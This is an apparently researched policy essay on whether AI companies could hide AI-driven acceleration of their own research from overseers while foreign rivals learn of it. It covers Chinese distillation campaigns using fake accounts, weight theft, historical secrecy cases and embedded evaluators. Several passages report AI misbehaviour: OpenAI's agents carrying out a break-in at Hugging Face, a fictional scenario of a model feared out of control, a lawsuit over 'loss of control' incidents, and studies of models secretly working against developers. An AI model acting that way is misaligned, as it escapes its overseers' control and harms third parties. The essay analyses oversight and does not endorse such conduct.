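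| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
| 8 September | The NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency | Six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot | Billions of tokens since 2024 |
| 10 September | Anthropic | Seven developers | Over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba alone |
| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot | "Wide-scale" |

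In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) named three companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. DeepSeek is the best known of them but accounted for the least traffic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026) reports that MiniMax had more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000, or about 1 percent of the total. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on programming and on getting a model to use other software, both also useful for automating research.

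Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* dates the 28.8 million exchanges to between 22 April and 5 June, and 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station that carried the September story, reported that the count of 151 million began in May. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have found more of it.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these attributions. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in February's, based on internet addresses, account data, patterns of behaviour and other companies' similar observations. It also had an interest in the result. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which had long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, argued that the campaigns justified them. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and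 Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted an expert who called the accusations an attempt to hold China back and noted that the whole industry uses distillation. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had already denied similar American accusations, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*.

The expert is right about the industry, but that doesn't answer the charge of using thousands of fake accounts. The accusations became more credible in September. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the three American agencies listed the model each Chinese company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. The agencies aren't neutral either, but they have their own sources of intelligence and don't compete with the Chinese companies.

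Toner told the Senate in April that a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation. Distillation mostly produces training data, which lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of its own work, but the developer still needs chips, a training method and people who know how to use them. In a February letter to a House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved beyond copying the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, and now combined generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training on preferred answers. This process still doesn't give them the original model's weights.

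Accounts differ on how much distillation matters. Toner thought it was probably not the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so quickly, though she said public information did not settle the question. The agencies called it the "critical core" of the accused companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both could be right, since a company can build its strategy around distillation and still get more of its progress from its engineers. Nobody has published an estimate of how far behind these companies would be without it.

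A rival learns very little from distillation about how much AI is accelerating AI research. Someone who asks Claude 151 million questions finds out what Claude can do, and perhaps how to build a model that does some of it, but the answers don't contain Anthropic's internal productivity figures. Distillation also works only on models the rival can access, so a rival could not have used it on the three unreleased models that METR described at Anthropic without first getting access to them.

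### What the open-model gap measures

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek wrote that its V4 trailed the best models "by approximately three to six months".

The gap between American and Chinese models measures what the models can do, so a short gap doesn't show that China knows what happens inside American companies. A Chinese model that matches an American one four months later might owe its abilities to stolen methods, distillation, published research or its developers' own ideas, and the gap would be four months in each case.

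A rival could also know all of an American company's methods and still fall behind for lack of computing power. DeepSeek released V4 late because it tried and failed to train the model on Chinese-made Huawei chips and had to go back to chips from the American company Nvidia.

The published gap also leaves out models that companies have not released. If an American company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a competitor four months behind the released version is about seven months behind the company's own researchers. A speedup inside the company could therefore go on for some time before it affected the published gap.

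### How well the companies could resist a state

Few public assessments of AI companies' security exist, and most of their evidence is old. Toner cited *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND. It found that leading AI companies could make many improvements immediately but would need large investments over several years to resist more sophisticated attackers. The companies have had more than two years to act on these findings.

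Toner herself thought in April 2026 that American AI companies remained vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Besides RAND's study, she relied on known thefts, including the OpenAI break-in and Ding's copying. She was on OpenAI's board in April 2023, so she was presumably among those the company told about the break-in. In her third example, only two weeks old at the time, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers. Such suppliers may be easier to rob than the AI companies themselves.

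Aschenbrenner had called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He had worked at the company, but he was also in a dispute with it over his dismissal. OpenAI rejected his description, and its head of security, Matt Knight, said in 2024 that the company had begun investing in security years before ChatGPT. Neither man published evidence that outsiders could check.

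Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a state espionage operator who used AI to run a campaign against several victims, which Anthropic thought would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were behind the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Watching for spies is a different job from watching AI agents, but a company that doesn't notice what its own agents are doing could plausibly miss a spy too.

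None of this shows how a well-defended AI company would do against a determined state. The companies may have improved their defences a great deal since 2024 without saying so, because describing them in detail helps attackers. A legislator who wanted to know how well they work would have to ask for a confidential test.

### What the silence proves

There is no public evidence that a foreign government has stolen the weights of a leading closed American model or learned how much AI has sped up research at any American company. The lack of public evidence is only very weak evidence that neither has happened.

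Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Chinese government knows such a figure, and a one in five chance that the public would find out within two years if it did. After two years of silence, that person should lower the first estimate from 50 percent to about 44 percent. The one in five is made up and may be too high. Klaus Fuchs began passing atomic secrets to Moscow in late 1941, and the public did not hear of it until 1950.

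It would be just as wrong to assume that China knows everything. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood predicted that attempts to take American AI would eventually involve substantial support from China's national security agencies, and he gave this as a reason to act early.

Toner asked the same month whether Chinese companies were coordinating their distillation, with or without their government's help, and urged American intelligence agencies to find out. The agencies partly answered in September, writing that the six companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). This leaves open whether the government receives what the companies learn from copying American models, which it could do without having ordered the copying.

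## Whether concealed AI acceleration would repeat the pattern

Suppose that an American AI company's own models made its research much faster, and that the company hid this. The claim that the result would resemble the atomic bomb or the bombing of Cambodia rests on three premises:

1. A rival state would learn of the acceleration before American overseers did.
2. The overseers would stay ignorant for some time afterwards.
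3. Their ignorance would matter.

The argument holds only if all three premises are true. Someone who gives each premise a 60 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about a 22 percent chance.

Overseers who didn't know about a dangerous AI speed-up would struggle to respond to it even if China didn't know either. China's knowledge matters because it removes the company's best excuse for not telling Congress, which is that it is keeping the secret from China.

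### Would a rival find out first?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects concealed AI acceleration to repeat the pattern. He argued in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, in April 2025, that the Chinese government would find out about an advanced AI project whether or not the American public did. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system at least as good as the best people at every mental task. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American company's model weights.

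*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the same month, depicts how this might happen. An American company keeps a powerful model for its own research in early 2027. A few dozen American officials know what the model can do, and so do Chinese spies inside the company. In February China steals the model's weights. The public learns only in October, from a leak, that insiders fear a later model is out of control. Congress and the public know far less than Beijing, but the White House keeps up because the company has briefed officials and tells them about the theft. The scenario shows what its authors think could happen, but it isn't evidence that these events will happen.

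There is good reason to doubt that a rival would be so well informed. A country can detect a spy plane overhead or a bombing raid on its territory, but Chinese sensors could not detect faster research in a San Francisco office. Satellites can photograph new data centres, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it found at Anthropic, so a rival counting data centres would have missed that acceleration.

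Spies and hackers might get the methods without learning how fast the research was going. Even METR, with Anthropic's cooperation, could estimate the rate only roughly. A foreign analyst with stolen Slack messages would probably do worse. If he took the employees' informal polls at face value, he might report to Beijing that Anthropic's research was going 12 times as fast.

A rival could also miss the acceleration, leaving both governments ignorant. Or the company could tell some overseers first, as the CIA did with the U-2. Kokotajlo expects a company to bring in the White House. He reasons that a President who knew nothing might shut the project down when an employee complained, whereas one who was already involved would treat the employee as a traitor. Similarly, the private briefings of five legislators on Cambodia made it harder to impeach Nixon for deceiving Congress.

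A rival is therefore more likely to find out about concealed AI acceleration before Congress does than before the President does, and more likely to know a company's methods than how fast it is progressing.

### Would overseers stay in the dark?

AI companies have so far voluntarily disclosed a good deal about their work. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A company that needs investors also has a reason to boast about fast research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic was planning a public share offering in November that could be the largest ever.

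But companies make these disclosures voluntarily, and they may become more tempted to stop. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a company whose models can do the work of AI researchers gains more by using them than by selling them to competitors, so the best models may never go on sale. Kokotajlo adds that executives would fear a public backlash and might privately fear that the government would shut them down.

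A company that wanted to hide a large speed-up would have to keep its own researchers quiet. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that researchers left Anthropic before September and spoke out about their fears of the technology. That autumn OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones.

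If he is right, employees are a less dependable source than they seem, whatever the real reason for the dismissals. They can also be slow to come forward. Major Hal Knight wrote to a senator about the bombing of Cambodia two and a half years after the campaign ended.

The law may help a little. California already receives confidential risk summaries, though companies need not disclose in them how much AI has sped up their research. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and proposals and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. Prosecutors and attorneys general can also use the courts to demand documents. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But a lawsuit can take years, and a state has to know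 something is wrong before it can sue.

Overseers therefore seem unlikely to go several years without knowing anything, as most of Congress did with the U-2. A gap of some months is much more plausible, because there has already been one. In July, Anthropic finished training the first of the three unreleased models that METR studied, and METR's account of them appeared on 5 November.

### What a six-month lag would hide

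A common measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent.

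Suppose the horizon doubles every four months and overseers learn about each new model six months after the company's researchers start using it. In six months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8. If the newest model that overseers know about can do ten-hour tasks, the company already has one that can do 28-hour tasks.

Both numbers are assumptions. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies usually announced a leading model's new ability three to nine months after the model gained it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months, which is now out of date. The table shows how far the company's best model would be ahead of the one overseers knew about.

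| Overseers' lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 4.8 times | 23 times |

The factor of 2.8 measures what the models can do, and it would be the same even if research were not accelerating. At a steady pace of research, the horizon would still double every four months, so it would grow 2.8 times over any six-month lag. A model that can do tasks 2.8 times as long also doesn't make research 2.8 times as fast, because people still have to choose the questions, check the answers and wait for computing time to run experiments.

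If acceleration cut the doubling time from four months to two, the length of tasks a model could complete would grow eightfold over the same six-month lag. An overseer who knew about the lag but not the acceleration would adjust for the delay at the old pace and estimate that the company had a model capable of 28-hour tasks, when the real figure would be 80 hours. Hiding the acceleration would therefore undermine the overseer's best way of correcting for old information.

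Whether this matters depends on what overseers would do with better information. The seven legislators who were told about the atomic bomb in 1944 used the information to find money for it. Senator Jim Banks would probably have been more demanding. According to his office, his August 2026 letter asked the Treasury how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful unreleased models, and how the government could prepare for such models doing AI research.

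Kokotajlo argues for telling more people because more outsiders would mean more chances to catch a mistake. He thinks that under secrecy a few dozen people would have to decide whether the newest AI systems could be trusted, while those systems were already helping to build their successors. He compares them to the physicists who had to work out whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists had well-tested equations, but he expects the people judging AI systems to have fewer calculations and rely more on speculation. This argument depends less on what legislators would do, and it holds even if no foreign government ever learns anything.

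### A company, a rate and an uncertain operator

The operators of all six American programs worked for the government. General Groves's superiors had to tell House leaders about the bomb in 1944 because they had run out of money they could spend without asking Congress. An AI company raises its own money, so it doesn't have to tell Congress about a program to fund it. It could keep the secret from the whole federal government, including the President.

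A company also has domestic competitors, so Sam McCandlish's worry about giving other developers a roadmap would apply even if China had stolen everything. This makes a company's silence harder to interpret than the Air Force's silence about Cambodia.

The hidden fact is also different because a figure for the pace of research goes out of date. A legislator who learned in 1944 that the Army was building an atomic bomb still knew it a year later. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September 2026, gave an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. METR's November figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An overseer briefed only in September would have had an outdated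 figure by November.

Anthropic may not know the size of the acceleration either. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence, and thezvi writes that they had not expected a substantial acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

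People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract of a 2025 METR experiment in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, when it had added 19 percent. Those tools are long out of date, and current ones plainly help more, but the programmers' confidence in their wrong answer is still a reason to be wary of such self-assessments.

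AI companies' uncertainty about their own pace of research weakens the comparison with the bomb. Fuchs could tell Moscow how the weapon worked because the people around him knew. A spy who copied every document an AI company had about its pace of research would be as unsure of that pace as the company. A company that underestimates its own speed would also leave overseers ignorant without hiding anything, which fits neither accidental nor chosen asymmetry. A law against concealment would not fix that unless it also required companies to measure the acceleration and report how sure they are.

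### Kokotajlo's openness and Aschenbrenner's secrecy

Kokotajlo once thought openness would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could. He would still keep the weights and code secret. But once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain tests, it would have to publish its best internal results, keep an up-to-date public explanation of why its systems were safe, and let employees criticise that explanation without permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company still used internally.

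His proposal to publish internal results fits what has happened since, because publishing scores regularly would have shown the acceleration at Anthropic sooner. Giving ten thousand researchers access is riskier, because some of them would probably be willing to help China distil models it cannot otherwise reach.

His historical comparison also needs a correction. He writes that the Manhattan Project's leaders kept it from Congress, fearing Congress would cut off their money, but failed to keep it from the Soviet Union. However, they did tell seven congressional leaders, who helped provide the money. A more serious problem is that one failure of secrecy can't show how likely the next one is. Most of his argument doesn't depend on China knowing about the concealed acceleration, but his reply to the objection that publishing would help China does.

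Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who had complained about its security, had the same fear of Chinese theft and called for much tighter secrecy. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that AI companies were protecting their most important research ideas so badly that they were in effect giving them to China. He wanted the companies to work in isolated data centres and secure buildings, vet their staff far more strictly, and get help from the intelligence agencies. He cited the American physicists who in 1940 held back a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists, who had tested impure graphite, turned to scarce heavy water instead, which slowed them down.

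This is a good example of how one unpublished number can set a rival back considerably, and it supports secrecy about methods. Aschenbrenner did not want to hide the work from Washington, since he expected the government to end up running it. But if companies followed his advice and it worked, China would not find out first, and fewer employees would know enough to warn anyone. Congress and the public could then know less than they do now, and the secrecy would be easier to justify.

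Both men would guard the weights and the methods. They disagree about whether the public should know how capable the newest systems are, and the answer depends largely on whether that knowledge would help China catch up. Kokotajlo has the better argument on this question, because a rival can learn from a published test score that something is possible, which is some help, but not how to do it.

AI Frontiers proposed something between the two. It urged the government to require companies to report on their most capable internal systems and their security plans, and to help the companies defend against foreign spies. Staff at companies whose models affect national security might need clearances.

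### Telling overseers without telling rivals

Closed briefings have a decent record of keeping secrets, as the U-2 showed. A briefing about AI acceleration could also leave out the most valuable secrets, because a committee doesn't need the training methods to know how fast research is going. METR's published estimate for Anthropic shows that the pace can, to some extent, be disclosed without the methods.

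But a committee that hears only the estimate has to trust whoever made it, so someone working for the committee needs to see the evidence. Stix and colleagues suggested that companies give cleared staff and selected government agencies a document on each powerful system before using it internally. In return, the government could offer energy supplies and better security. The document would arrive earlier than a report on a model's release, and a cleared specialist could question it. It would also be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services, so the agency would need better security than the company.

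It may also make sense to share some information with a rival deliberately. In his letter, Banks recommended raising the risks of undisclosed models with Chinese officials. He reasoned that if a safety rule is worth adopting even when no other country does, the United States loses nothing by asking China to adopt it too, even if China cheats.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. In principle this could work well, because outsiders could see the secrets and publish only their conclusions. Apollo Research welcomed the idea on 30 September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

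The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still, on 5 October, seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but it kept the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

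Both companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, since the spy Klaus Fuchs came to Los Alamos as a visiting scientist from an allied country. But an employee may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is watching.

Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay for the work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

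Anthropic then went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), posted on 15 October, which announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a METR team that would publish its risk assessments. METR, which takes no payment, is more independent than Accenture. Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company did. If that happens, METR would be well placed to follow the acceleration from month to month.

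OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They cover four organisations:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception |
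| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four projects is designed to measure how much AI is speeding up OpenAI's research. They are also small or short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

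The evaluators have much less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo may speak freely only with people OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

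Apollo did win some useful rights, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so publicly. Mowshowitz is right that the program is welcome but doesn't meet Altman's promise.

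Even with full access, evaluators would lack an overseer's legal power to demand a document or stop a project. Under Apollo's terms, a senator could read that OpenAI had refused to confirm something an employee said. To find out what the employee said, the senator would still need a subpoena or the company's cooperation.
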